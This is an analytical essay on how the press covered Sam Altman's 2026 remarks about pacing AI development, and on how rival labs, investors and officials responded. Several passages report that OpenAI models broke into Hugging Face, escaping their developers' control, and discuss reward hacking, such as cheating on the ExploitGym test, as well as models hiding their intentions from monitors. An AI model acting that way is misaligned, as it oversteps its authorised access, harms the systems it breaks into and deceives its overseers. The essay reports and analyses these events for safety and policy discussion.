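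The Indian broadcaster NDTV described Altman's position in three different ways in one article. Its headline was *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, 1,000+ Tech Staffers Back Slowing AI Development*. Below that, NDTV wrote that he "has called for pacing", and in the first sentence of the article that he had acknowledged development "may need to be paced". Only the last description matches what he said. The headline also groups Altman with the signatories of the Pacing the Frontier letter, which he had not signed when it appeared.

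Altman's remark to reporters in Washington, "We've talked about the need to pace it", changed in a similar way over a longer period. On 30 July Axios reported that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials. The quotation marks were around "need", which was Altman's word, but not around "slow", which wasn't. On 5 August, in an item for readers in the Seattle area, Axios (2026) repeated the sentence without the quotation marks. Both times it printed the real quotation nearby, so attentive readers could see the difference. The Motley Fool's headline, *Sam Altman Told the White House He Supports Slowing AI Development*, then turned a topic of conversation into a declaration of support. The summary at the top of the article was milder, with OpenAI recognising that development "may need to slow down" when safety can't keep up.

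Semafor, a news site, changed its account within a day. On the morning of 29 July, its *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026) kept the word "pace" and quoted Altman on how viscerally he had felt the break-in. By the evening, Semafor was reporting that he supported legislation to slow AI development. The later report looks too strong. According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*, Altman did not commit to mandatory vetting of frontier models, although he thought it important that the federal government be able to test models with new levels of capability. It would be odd for him to support a law that slows development but hesitate over compulsory testing, which would restrict OpenAI less.

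Many outlets reported the letter together with the podcast. Changing "pace" to "slow" is less fair to the letter, because the signatories had asked only for tools to pace AI development. Nolan made this clear in her article, although her headline mentioned an "AI slowdown plan". Most headline writers respected the distinction. Byoviral's *More Than 1,100 AI Workers Call for US to Pace Tech Growth* (2026), a page that tracks how news stories spread, lists eight headlines, of which five use "pace" or "pacing" and only CNN's uses "slowdown". Reuters used neither word and wrote of a "global effort to manage risks". NBC News was the most exact, writing that scientists "ask U.S. for tools to pace AI development".

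CNN's Gold, in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, wrote that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development, when the letter had asked for the tools to make a slowdown possible. AFP covered Altman's remarks carefully but misdescribed the letter, reporting that the signatories wanted help to "slow down the release of the most advanced AI models" when the letter was about their development.

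### The case for a reversal

Few of the reports said outright that Altman or OpenAI had changed position. In the table, "partly" marks reports that presented the remark as new or surprising but did not call it a reversal.

| Outlet | Date in 2026 | Wording of the headline | Reversal claimed? | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFP, in The Standard | Undated | Slowdown "may be needed" | No | Long quotations from the podcast, with Altman's conditions |
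| AFP, in the Inquirer | Undated | Leaders "call for" a slowdown | No | Practically the same text |
| Semafor, morning | 29 July | Leaders "back calls for US to pace" | No | The podcast and the letter |
| Semafor, evening | 29 July | Altman "supports AI regulation" | Yes: OpenAI "changed tack" | Altman's visit to Congress, soon after the break-in |
| CBS News | 29 July | Workers "call for a slowdown" | Not in the headline or opening | The letter and Altman's meetings in Washington |
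| Fortune (Nolan) | 29 July | Workers "are asking for" help with a "slowdown plan" | No | The letter and interviews with outside experts |
| Axios | 30 July | "Momentum grows" for a slowdown | Partly: the break-in "rattled even Altman" | The podcast and his remarks on Capitol Hill |
| Forkast (Park) | By 30 July | Altman "Calls for Pacing" | Yes: the break-in forced him "to reverse his position" | His criticism of the 2023 pause letter |
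| NDTV | Undated | Leaders "Back Slowing" | Partly: "In a first" | The podcast, the letter and a post by OpenAI |

The journalists who saw a change compared the remarks with OpenAI's reputation for speed. TechCrunch cited "years of pushing full speed ahead", and Axios called Altman "a leading proponent of AI acceleration" in an industry "built entirely on the promise of relentless acceleration". That reputation made even a hedged remark about restraint newsworthy. CBS News added that slowing down "runs counter to firms' business goals", which makes the remark more surprising, since people seldom argue against their own commercial interests without a reason.

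The coverage attributed the change to the break-in. Semafor wrote that OpenAI changed its approach "after two of its agents went rogue", and Park wrote that the break-in had forced Altman to act. Altman encouraged this explanation by discussing pacing and the break-in together, and by saying how strongly the break-in had affected him. OpenAI had also stopped some of its training (or its testing, according to AFP), which went further than publishing an essay about perhaps doing so one day.

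Only Park compared Altman's new position with an earlier one, but the evidence was weak, because Altman had partly agreed with the 2023 pause letter even as he criticised it. Altman's Senate testimony of May 2025, in which he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", would have made Park's case much stronger. Little more than a year later, Altman told reporters at the Capitol that the need to pace AI was in everyone's interest, a real change in what he emphasised to politicians.

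NDTV wrongly reported that Altman had acknowledged the possible need for pacing "for the first time". He had done so in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in 2023 and again in June 2026, weeks before the podcast. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported on a blog post in which Altman and Jakub Pachocki proposed an international organisation to oversee AI. They wanted it to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work and society's resilience could keep up. Gizmodo noted that calls for a slowdown were already growing.

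In June, before OpenAI's models broke into anything, Altman had already accepted publicly that the world might need to slow frontier development, and for nearly the same reason. His June post suggests that the break-in didn't change his mind, though it may have made the matter more urgent to him and probably explains why he raised it in an interview that was mostly about growth. Axios's account fits this better than Park's. It traced the pressure for government action back over several months, to Anthropic's disclosure in April of a model that could find long-hidden security flaws and its call in June for a coordinated way to pause. Axios's history presents Altman as one of several people moving in the same direction, and the break-in as one of several shocks.

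In June, some journalists had already reported a change of course. The Decoder wrote in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* that OpenAI was "backing away" from its plan for fully autonomous AI research by March 2028 and now talked of humans and machines working in "tandem". The Decoder found OpenAI's post much more cautious in tone than the goal the company had announced the previous autumn. If that reading is right, any shift began before the events that Semafor and Park used to explain it.

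### Automated summaries and the word "pivot"

Automated summaries repeated the idea that Altman had reversed his position, but with fewer of the doubts. Recall's page on the *Equity* episode, for example, begins by saying that Altman "expressed a shift in perspective". It then notes that he had called for pacing rather than a total pause, and that sceptics expected the incentives to win. Later it drops those qualifications and describes him as moving towards "a position that advocates for slowing down the industry". Anyone who read only the first or the last of these lines would think the hosts had reported a change of mind, although O'Kane doubted that the caution would last. Recall also says that OpenAI and Anthropic signed the petition, but the people who signed were employees. TechCrunch had correctly written that the two companies supported it.

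Byoviral's *Sam Altman and AI's decel debate* (2026), apparently an automated brief on the TechCrunch article and related coverage, reused the title of Ha's piece and described a growing debate over deceleration. Its note on how the story ended described the industry as calling for help to pace development and raised the question of whether OpenAI had already paused some of its work. The note left out Ha's objection to the whole choice and the hosts' criticism of OpenAI's security.

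The same thing happened to the letter. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the letter, *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* (2026), has an inaccurate title, though the summary, which is labelled as AI-generated, correctly describes the employees as wanting "mechanisms for intentionally controlling the pace" of development. The monitor carries a warning that its contents are not the OECD's official views, but a title with the OECD's name beside it is easy to quote as an official view.

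Software may also have written Park's article for Forkast, which contains the table's most explicit claim that Altman had reversed his position. But people in newsrooms had already strengthened Altman's wording without software, in TechCrunch's first headline and in the Inquirer's.

No identifiable author in these July reports called Altman's remarks a "pivot". The articles by AFP, Axios, NDTV, Nolan and Park do not use the word. The Motley Fool wrote "pivoted" about the hacking model, in the security sense of using one break-in to reach the next target. On 11 September, Hafsa Naeem Baig wrote of a "strategic pivot" in The News International's *Sam Altman says OpenAI open to slower AI development amid safety scrutiny* (2026), but she was describing a meeting at which Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down. The word is common in business journalism, so others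 may well have used it earlier, and her article is not evidence of what reporters thought in July.

"Faster is better" is even harder to trace. It is also missing from those five July articles, and there is no good basis for attributing it to Altman. The closest phrase with a known source is "full speed ahead", which was TechCrunch's wording.

On the same day as Baig's article, The News International published her colleague Pareesa Afreen's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026), though Altman had been talking about it since at least June. The Decoder described OpenAI as backing away from an ambitious goal in June, Semafor said it was changing course in July, and Baig said it was pivoting in September, each time towards more caution. Since a company can't reverse three times in the same direction, either OpenAI was moving gradually, or it kept restating a position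 it already held and reporters treated each statement as new.

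## Why did some commentators doubt that OpenAI had changed course?

People gave several reasons for discounting Altman's remark. Sean O'Kane predicted on *Equity* that the AI labs' caution would last only as long as their incentives favored it. Some questioned Altman's motives, since OpenAI needs money and could gain from rules that hold back cheaper rivals. Others argued that even if he was sincere, he had chosen the wrong remedy or had not committed himself to anything.

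### Revenue and the stock-market listing

Kirsten Korosec asked on the same podcast how OpenAI could bring in revenue, raise money and carry out a successful IPO (its first sale of shares on the stock market) while pacing development. "I don't know if they can do that," she said, according to TechCrunch's transcript. Her doubt was about OpenAI's finances, so it applies even if Altman was honest.

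In June, Dean Ball, who by July was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued that delay is expensive. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he said that a laboratory has only the few months after a model's release to earn back what it spent on training, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Ball was objecting to government limits on access to new models, but a company that holds itself back also loses time to earn that money back.

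The finances change if every company slows down together, because each model then stays at the frontier for longer and has more time to pay for itself. This is probably the best argument for the more cynical view that slowing down is itself a revenue strategy. People mostly offered that view as a jibe. thezvi mentions critics who attribute such efforts to profit, but names none. The anonymous satirical newsletter The Hallucination HQ wondered in *Sam Altman finds the brakes* (2026) whether Altman had the instincts of "someone who's already won the race and would prefer others jog".

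OpenAI wasn't in the lead, though. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert ranked OpenAI's best model in July second, behind Anthropic's, with a Chinese model third. A freeze would have kept OpenAI second, and a slowdown that did not bind the Chinese companies would have helped them catch up.

OpenAI's finances that month at least partly answer Korosec's question. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told employees that annualised recurring revenue in July alone was higher than in the whole second quarter, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. OpenAI had launched its GPT-5.6 models only weeks earlier, so the figure may show how much it depends on new releases. But Bret Taylor, the board's chair, pointed to customers who had run up high bills with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and looked for an alternative. If OpenAI can win customers on price, it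 can wait longer for its next model. Korosec's doubt would look much weaker if OpenAI held back a model that was ready to sell while its competitors released theirs.

O'Kane thought the timing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's stock market listings helped explain why Altman could talk this way. OpenAI had confidentially filed to go public, but Altman had raised the possibility of waiting until 2027. Anthropic was already talking to bankers about an earlier listing, so it had to consider how investors would react to its statements. O'Kane thought it was "smart of Altman" to use this advantage, though he did not know whether it was the motive.

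Events that week count against O'Kane's argument. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory safety testing on 27 July and signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which Altman had not signed when it appeared. Anthropic's coming listing may have restricted what Amodei could say, but he still went further than Altman. In September, IANS's *Sam Altman backs call for slower AI development, rules out OpenAI IPO* (2026) reported that Altman supported a more cautious pace and that OpenAI was unlikely to go public that year. That report at least fits O'Kane's account. A better test will come when OpenAI prepares to list. If Altman stops talking about pacing then, O'Kane was probably right that the delay had freed him to speak.

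### Kimi K3 and the protection of incumbents

On 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Moonshot publishes the model's trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). In a broader ranking, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less.

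Moonshot released the parameters on 27 July, the day before Altman's interview came out. According to the chapter list for Invest Like The Best, Altman and O'Shaughnessy discussed Kimi and open-source AI just before turning to the break-in. A suspicious listener could easily conclude that Altman wanted to slow the industry down because a cheap competitor had just caught up.

Much of the material for this suspicion came from Ball. "Open-weight models are inherently decelerationist," he wrote in a post about Kimi K3. Lambert explained that a strong open model lowers closed laboratories' margins, leaving them less profit to spend on the next model. Investors also expect the laboratories to be worth less in the long run, so they become less willing to fund them. Both effects slow progress at the frontier. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Ball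 went on to warn that a world dominated by open models could end in "full AI communism". Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* recorded that some readers accused him of defending his employer.

The post shows that OpenAI had a commercial reason to fear models like Kimi K3. But Ball was surprised that self-described accelerationists would welcome something that slows the frontier. That is an odd complaint from a company that wants such a slowdown. The suspicion makes sense only if OpenAI wanted its competitors to slow down more than OpenAI itself did.

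David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly President Trump's AI czar, had been making a similar charge for some time. In Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he blamed "companies seeking regulatory capture" for some of the pressure for controls. That was eleven days before the podcast, so he cannot have meant Altman's remark. In August he set out the argument in more detail, with Amodei as his target (Fortune, 2026). He argued that a leading laboratory uses fear of AI to persuade the government to pass strict rules that the laboratory can easily meet, and that the rules then eliminate start-ups and open-source models.

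The policy analyst Adam Thierer extended the criticism to OpenAI, calling it outrageous for the country's two leading labs to ask for global limits on the whole sector, according to The AI Daily Brief. Park thought even Altman's idea of industry-run evaluation would protect established companies, because newcomers would lack the credibility and access to evaluators it requires.

OpenAI's own conduct is the best reply to the suspicion that it wanted protection from Kimi K3. On 24 July, four days before the interview appeared, it joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others in signing a letter in support of open-weight models, Axios reported. Anthropic did not sign. The signatories urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on such models, according to Transformer, so OpenAI was publicly opposing the kind of rule that would have protected it best from Kimi K3.

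Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* does leave some room for self-interest. It describes unlawful efforts "to extract value from closed models" as a legitimate concern and calls for targeted legal measures against them. Such measures could hurt Chinese competitors, but asking for them is very different from asking the government to keep newcomers out.

Altman's warning on the podcast about people who "want to concentrate power" is weaker evidence than the letter. He also said any slowdown should not feel like regulatory capture, but someone planning to capture a regulator would have good reason to say the same. By signing the letter, OpenAI took a public position that would be embarrassing to abandon.

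Whether a pacing agreement would favor OpenAI depends largely on whom it binds. If it limited only the most capable models, Moonshot could keep improving until it reached the limit, and OpenAI would lose its lead. If every developer had to pay for expensive tests, OpenAI could absorb the cost more easily than a small company. Altman and his co-founders favored the first approach in 2023, proposing to exempt models below a high threshold. The charge that OpenAI is protecting incumbents would become much more convincing if it later lobbied for rules that burdened weaker models or banned open ones.

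Commentators also disagreed about how much OpenAI had to fear from Kimi K3. The Decoder wrote that the model threatened the business models of Western laboratories, while Stratechery thought that "the frontier labs will be fine". Lambert took the economic threat seriously but still expected OpenAI and Anthropic to remain among the most valuable companies. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within days because it lacked the computing power to meet demand, and OpenAI had spent heavily on computing power. The timing also counts against the theory, because Altman and Pachocki had proposed in June, weeks before Moonshot unveiled the model, an international body that could slow frontier development.

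### The case that Altman meant it

Scott Alexander offered a qualified defence of Altman in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. Some people had dismissed the alarm over the break-in as marketing, reasoning that a frightening model is also an impressive one. Alexander replied that OpenAI would not invent an incident that made it stop training, because a pause could disrupt its product cycle and reduce its profits.

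The strength of this argument depends on what OpenAI paused. OpenAI said it had never meant to release the prototype, so pausing work on that model alone might have cost it little in sales. Pausing all its models would have been expensive. Alexander noted that Altman had not said which it was, and promised to "eat crow" if OpenAI had needed to rearrange its chips anyway and had passed the interruption off as a safety measure. The best evidence would be internal records of what stopped and for how long. In August, OpenAI announced a training pause that mtslive described in *OpenAI Paces the Frontier* as the first in its history. The announcement made the marketing theory harder to defend.

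Alexander was less impressed by Altman's emotion. Altman knew the literature on AI risk, where models escaping their developers' control is a standard prediction, so Alexander could not see why an escape had shocked him. Alexander would have trusted him more if he had said he expected it. Even if Altman was only performing concern because it had become useful, Alexander thought that would be a small good sign.

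Alexander also suggested a political motive. He thought Altman's wording was close enough to the Pacing the Frontier letter to be a covert allusion, and that Altman might have hoped to please both OpenAI's safety-minded staff and the Trump administration by alluding to the letter without signing it. Alexander gave perhaps a 30% chance to a rumour that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the letter and had let safety organisations front it so that it would look less like collusion. His only evidence for either idea was the pattern of signatures and endorsements.

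Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, based his view on years of conversation with Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Transformer quoted him as saying that all three were very competitive and eager to be first, and that each believed things would be safest if he was. Irving added that they all agreed this "risks destroying the world".

If Irving is right, Altman's fear of AI is real but doesn't predict that he will slow down, so the argument over his sincerity settles less than either side hoped. He can be afraid of what AI might do and race to build it for that very reason, which is close to what OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter.

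Kate Aronoff (2026) argued in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* that technology executives benefit when the public debates their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies. Her point is fair about policy, since a good law would work whether or not Altman was sincere. But his motives matter more while there is no such law and the decision to slow down is largely his.

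### Nathan Calvin's objection

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI criticised OpenAI's response to the break-in rather than Altman's motives. He warned that deactivating the prototype could give false reassurance. His warning rests on the idea of reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task as its developers intended. If training methods caused the behaviour, a successor that OpenAI trains the same way may well behave the same way.

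Nolan reported that some people traced this to how OpenAI had trained the models. It had used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. OpenAI had rewarded the models for solving cybersecurity problems, perhaps without checking closely enough how they did it. If cheating repeatedly earned the reward, the models would have learned to cheat.

The test itself, ExploitGym, may have had a similar flaw. It measured whether a model could use a particular weakness to break into a system. According to an analysis by David Spies that Alexander quoted, its designers knew that some of the puzzles had other solutions, but left them in and had a language model judge afterwards whether each solution was the intended one. A model that found two ways in had no way to determine which would count, so it could either accept a good chance of failing or find the answers. Alexander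 worried that OpenAI's training exercises contain the same kind of mistake, which would teach models that honest work scores worse than cheating.

OpenAI's account also supports Calvin. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, took part in the break-in alongside the prototype, and OpenAI did not withdraw it. Even if retiring models were enough to solve the problem, OpenAI would have had to retire both.

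Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offered a possible reply. He suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models involved no alignment training, the stage at which developers teach a model to behave as they want. If so, the break-in is weak evidence about models that do get this training. He stressed that this was a guess, and he was not sure the training would have prevented the break-in.

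Beth Barnes, of the evaluation organisation METR, gave OpenAI credit for keeping to its policy of not punishing models when they write about cheating in their reasoning. Developers can read that reasoning, so punishing the model is a tempting quick fix, but the model might learn to hide its intentions and go on cheating.

Besides switching off one model, OpenAI paused some training and tightened the controls on its research systems. These steps make another escape less likely but do not reduce a model's tendency to attempt one.

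In August, Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to the company, explained what a deeper change would involve, in comments that appear in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (thezvi). As far as he knew, only about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers worked on keeping self-improving AI aligned and under control. He thought that patching the most common form of cheating in the latest model helped OpenAI ship it, but that bigger underlying problems kept growing.

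One of the experiments he proposed would test Calvin's objection almost directly. OpenAI would repair or delete every exercise from earlier training that a model could cheat on, train a new model on what was left, and see whether it still cheated. If it did not, the exercises were the cause and OpenAI would know how to fix them. If it did, the problem would be more fundamental than Calvin had suggested. The number of researchers working on such questions is a better sign of a change of course than the fate of one prototype.

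Andrew Curran, an independent writer on AI, worried that the harsh language about deactivation could make matters worse. Future models will probably train on public accounts of the incident, and he thought they might learn never to report an escape or surrender. This is speculation, and Curran did not believe the prototype had bad intentions.

### A commitment without a threshold

Altman's phrase "may have to" commits nobody to anything. He did not say when, by how much or at what level of capability OpenAI would slow down, so nobody could later show that he had broken his word. OpenAI's endorsement of the Pacing the Frontier letter has the same weakness, since it places the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

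Ball defined pacing even more loosely. He said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". On that definition, OpenAI could speed up considerably after July and still say that it was pacing itself, though most readers of the headlines would not have called that slowing down. The definition makes sense if AI is about to start improving itself at enormous speed, which Ball and the other signatories wanted to be able to control.

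Critics of the letter complained that its signatories were asking the government to stop them from doing work they could stop themselves. "Please government, stop the very work I am doing," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, in a parody that The AI Daily Brief reprinted. Landymore (2026) made the same joke about Altman in December, wishing in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that there were "someone who could do something about it".

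Alexander thought it would be a mistake for one company to stop alone. He estimated that removing any single lab would slow progress by less than 10%, and that progress might even speed up as that lab's researchers and computing power moved to the leader. The most careful company would also lose its influence over the others.

Irving disagreed, arguing that each laboratory has a "unilateral slowdown button" that also slows the others, because stopping becomes easier once one laboratory has stopped. thezvi was not yet convinced, but was less sure than two weeks earlier. OpenAI's August pause was unilateral but covered only some of its training, so it was a weak test of how rivals would react if a laboratory stopped altogether.

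A company that accepts Alexander's argument can still firmly promise to stop if the others do. Michael Trazzi, who organised protests at the laboratories' offices, demanded this promise. Alexander noted that several chief executives had informally said something similar but had never followed it up. He wanted the laboratories to lobby for a coordinated slowdown, declare their support for it even at the risk of an antitrust lawsuit, and assign staff to work out the details. He also wanted them to take seriously promises like the one in OpenAI's 2018 Charter to stop competing with a rival and assist it. By the end of July, Altman had talked to the White House about pacing, which partly met the call for lobbying, but he had not promised to stop if the others did.

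Altman could reply that competition law stands in the way, since he had said on the podcast that a joint slowdown must not feel like collusion. To get around this, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond proposed using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which already allows the US government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and protect them from antitrust claims. Such an agreement would set up an industry body that could share safety practices and enforce coordinated delays. If OpenAI asked for one and offered a threshold of its own, the charge of weak commitment would be much less convincing. Altman moved some way in this direction in September, when he said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, according to The Next Web.

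Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, expected a slowdown even if nobody planned one. He argued that companies would hold back dangerous models for fear of being blamed for a catastrophe, and that the government would then bar unsafe releases and eventually restrict what companies could test internally. Hashim acknowledged that this might be "hopelessly optimistic or naive". If he was right, delayed releases at OpenAI would not by themselves prove that Altman had changed his mind, because fear of blame and government pressure could also have caused them.

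## How did rival companies, investors and officials respond?

Most of the statements that journalists set beside Altman's were not replies to him. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all published their positions before the podcast came out on 28 July. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published his in The Wall Street Journal the same day. President Trump spoke on 29 July, but he was answering a question about the Hugging Face break-in. Altman had joined an existing debate, mostly about who should test powerful models and whether Americans should use Chinese ones.

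### Anthropic and mandatory testing

On 4 June, nearly two months before the podcast, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Anthropic would support a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). A deal among American companies alone would therefore not have met its condition.

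In July Anthropic endorsed the Pacing the Frontier letter. In a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the company cited its research on AI systems that build their own successors and called for tools to pace development "so society can prepare". The statement combines the letter's reason for pacing with Altman's, but Anthropic was responding to the employees and did not mention Altman.

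Amodei's proposals of 27 July came out of a separate dispute over open-weight models. Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting to ban them to protect its business, and in a statement on its website he denied that it had ever asked for a ban. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He also wanted mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

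The measures on chips and distillation would hold back Chinese developers but not Anthropic. They could still make pacing easier, because a bigger American lead would let American laboratories slow down with less risk of being overtaken. Only the testing would restrict Anthropic. Amodei thought testing would have to be global and include China to be effective, which he considered possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

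Amodei disputed the idea that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that a capable model might quickly help somebody turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Altman hoped that pacing would give society time to "harden". Software companies can repair many weaknesses in weeks or months, but if Amodei is right about biology, hardening against biological threats would require a far longer delay than anything Altman suggested.

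### Who would decide, who would pay and who would be exempt

Park called Altman's approach "structurally opposed" to Amodei's, because Altman wanted the laboratories to set up the evaluators and Amodei wanted the law to require testing. Hassabis had proposed something in between on 14 July. Semafor reported that he wanted the United States to create a standards body. Companies would submit new models to it 30 days before launch, and it could coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories if it found major risks. Compliance would be voluntary at first.

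| | Amodei | Altman | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models? | Independent testers | Independent bodies that the laboratories create, and also the federal government | A standards body under federal oversight |
| Who can block a release? | The government | He backed no outside power to block one | Nobody at first, though binding rules might follow |
| Who pays? | Developers would bear the cost of complying, in Park's analysis | Congress, for the government's tests; he named no funder for the industry's bodies | The industry |
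| Who is exempt? | Less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities | He named no threshold | Models below the frontier |

Altman's column combines two proposals. In June he urged Congress to fund government testing of models without giving the government authority to block them, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. The proposal for industry-run bodies comes from Park's paraphrase of the podcast. On Capitol Hill in July, Altman still did not endorse compulsory vetting. So both men wanted outsiders to examine frontier models, and disagreed mainly about what should happen when a model fails.

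Altman was more willing to give the government power over pacing itself. Axios reported that he wanted the government to control both the tools and the decisions, so that democratic processes would govern them. It seems inconsistent to let officials slow a whole industry but not stop a single model. One explanation is that an emergency power would not affect OpenAI until somebody used it, while compulsory testing would affect every major release.

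Park also argued that established laboratories could absorb the costs of Amodei's testing and smaller ones could not. The framework that Anthropic published in June would largely avoid this problem. Quartz (2026) reported that it would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), and only if the developer earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A small company could therefore build a dangerous model and escape the rules. In July Amodei wrote of all "sufficiently capable" models. Rules that broad would close this gap but could again burden a small developer with a very capable model.

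Altman was closer to Hassabis. He was among the industry leaders who praised Hassabis's idea of a standards body, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. That praise did not commit him to obeying such a body, but he gave it before OpenAI knew that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Hassabis had raised the option of a coordinated slowdown two weeks before Altman's podcast, with less press attention. Several of his senior colleagues then signed the employees' letter, including Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. In a comment that thezvi reprinted, Neel Nanda, a researcher there, expected a joint slowdown to be difficult to arrange and thought it "obviously good" to prepare the option early.

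### Zuckerberg's case for acceleration

Zuckerberg (2026), in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, made the best-known argument on the other side. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he wrote that the main question about superintelligence was whether it would be "centralized and restricted to a few institutions" or available to everyone. He thought spreading it widely would make people prosperous and preserve a balance of power.

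He also gave more practical reasons. Quartz (2026) reported his view that the benefits of distributing AI broadly outweigh the risks "by quite a margin". He objected to government reviews of 30 or 60 days because the field moves so quickly that even a month matters. He opposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models and did not expect one to work. He also wanted policymakers to remove obstacles to breakthroughs such as new medicines.

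Semafor wrote that Zuckerberg "disagreed" with the companies that backed pacing. He did, but his column came out on the same day as the podcast and the letter, so he probably didn't write it in response to either. Quartz read the column as aimed partly at warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic about lost jobs.

Zuckerberg and Altman held similar views on the concentration of power. Altman had said on the podcast that he was terrified of a small group keeping AI to itself, which is very close to Zuckerberg's complaint. But wide access does not require acceleration. A government could slow work on the next generation of models while everyone used the present one, which would give weaker developers time to catch up. Zuckerberg's case for speed depends more on his claims about benefits and competition, so someone who shares his fear of gatekeepers could still reject it.

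Meta was not united behind him. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and a vice-president of AI research, Dawn Song, signed the Pacing the Frontier letter.

In an August essay, Zuckerberg called for America to build energy capacity faster and defended distillation, arguing that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Fortune (2026) reported that critics found the message self-serving. Meta had forecast up to $145 billion of capital spending for the year, which gave it a reason to oppose restraint, much as OpenAI's need for revenue gave people a reason to doubt Altman.

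### Nvidia, xAI and Hugging Face

On 24 July, Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued on X that open models give American developers and defenders more tools, and he promoted the open-weights letter. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, described the post as a warning to the AI industry. That week Huang also called the latest Chinese models "excellent" and said people should use them. These remarks concerned access to models and did not address whether Nvidia would accept slower development, a question in which it has an obvious interest because it sells chips for training.

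OpenAI signed the same letter, but perhaps later than its date suggests. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists it as "a later signer", and Quartz still reported on 29 July that it had not signed. If Quartz was up to date, OpenAI joined only after the podcast, and its signature is weaker evidence that Altman already opposed protection from cheap rivals when he spoke. Some earlier evidence comes from a press event reported on 24 July, where OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that "having more models is a good thing", although he did not go so far as to oppose a ban on Chinese ones (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

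Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was the only leading American lab that thezvi described as "conspicuously missing" from the employees' letter. Quartz counted Musk among the advocates of open-weight AI. Neither is a response to Altman, and employees may decline to sign for many reasons, including fear of their employer.

Hugging Face responded to the break-in. Besides its chief executive's call for fuller disclosure, the company published a technical account that put the number of hacking actions at 17,600 between 9 and 13 July. It also complained, Forlini reported, that the American model it first turned to for help during the attack was useless for defence because of the model's safeguards against hacking. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

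Anyone who wants to give society time to strengthen its defenses has to take that experience seriously. Extra time alone won't fix weaknesses, and defenders may need models nearly as strong as the attackers'. Brockman made a similar point when he said defenders should be able to use ten times as much computing power as anyone else. This supports giving defenders early access to finished models, which a laboratory can do while it delays training the next one.

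### The Trump administration

Trump said in the Oval Office on 29 July, with Huang in the room, "We're looking at controls." In his fullest answer, printed in *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026), he said that China had "virtually no controls" and that he did not want to restrict American companies so much that they would "come in second to China". He added that whoever "wins with AI" was "going to win".

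The Morning reported that Trump was answering a reporter's question about OpenAI's tools breaking into other companies, and he did not mention pacing in the quoted remarks. "Controls" could mean better security, tests before release or limits on development, and only limits on development would be pacing in Altman's sense.

The Morning described a change of tone from an administration that had been more hands-off. In practice, the administration had already intervened a good deal by the time Trump was considering controls. Gioino (2026) recalled in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* that a Commerce Department order of 12 June had forced Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

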